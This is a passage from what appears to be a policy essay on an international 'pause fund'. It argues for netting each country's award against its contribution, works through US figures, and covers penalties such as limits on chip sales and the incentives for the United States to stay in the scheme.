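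When a fund owes money to a late payer, it can collect more simply by paying that country less. The oil fund already withholds compensation from governments that neglect their duties. A pause fund could go further and settle only the difference between each country's award and its contribution. On the UN scale, it would subtract the American contribution of 22 billion dollars from the American award of 72 billion and pay the remaining 50 billion. Congress would never have to approve a payment to the fund, and the United States could not fall into arrears. The fund would need to collect only 50 billion dollars in cash.

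Netting would leave the United States with a funding problem at home. The Treasury would receive 50 billion dollars for companies that had lost 72 billion, and Congress would have to provide the remaining 22 billion or leave the companies partly uncompensated. Netting would also do little to make net payers such as China contribute, so the fund would still need penalties for them, like trade measures or limits on chip sales.

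For the United States, the main penalty for leaving would be losing its yearly payment from the fund. With the fund, it would have a reason to stay as long as it valued the added safety at more than 22 billion dollars a year, compared with 72 billion without the fund.
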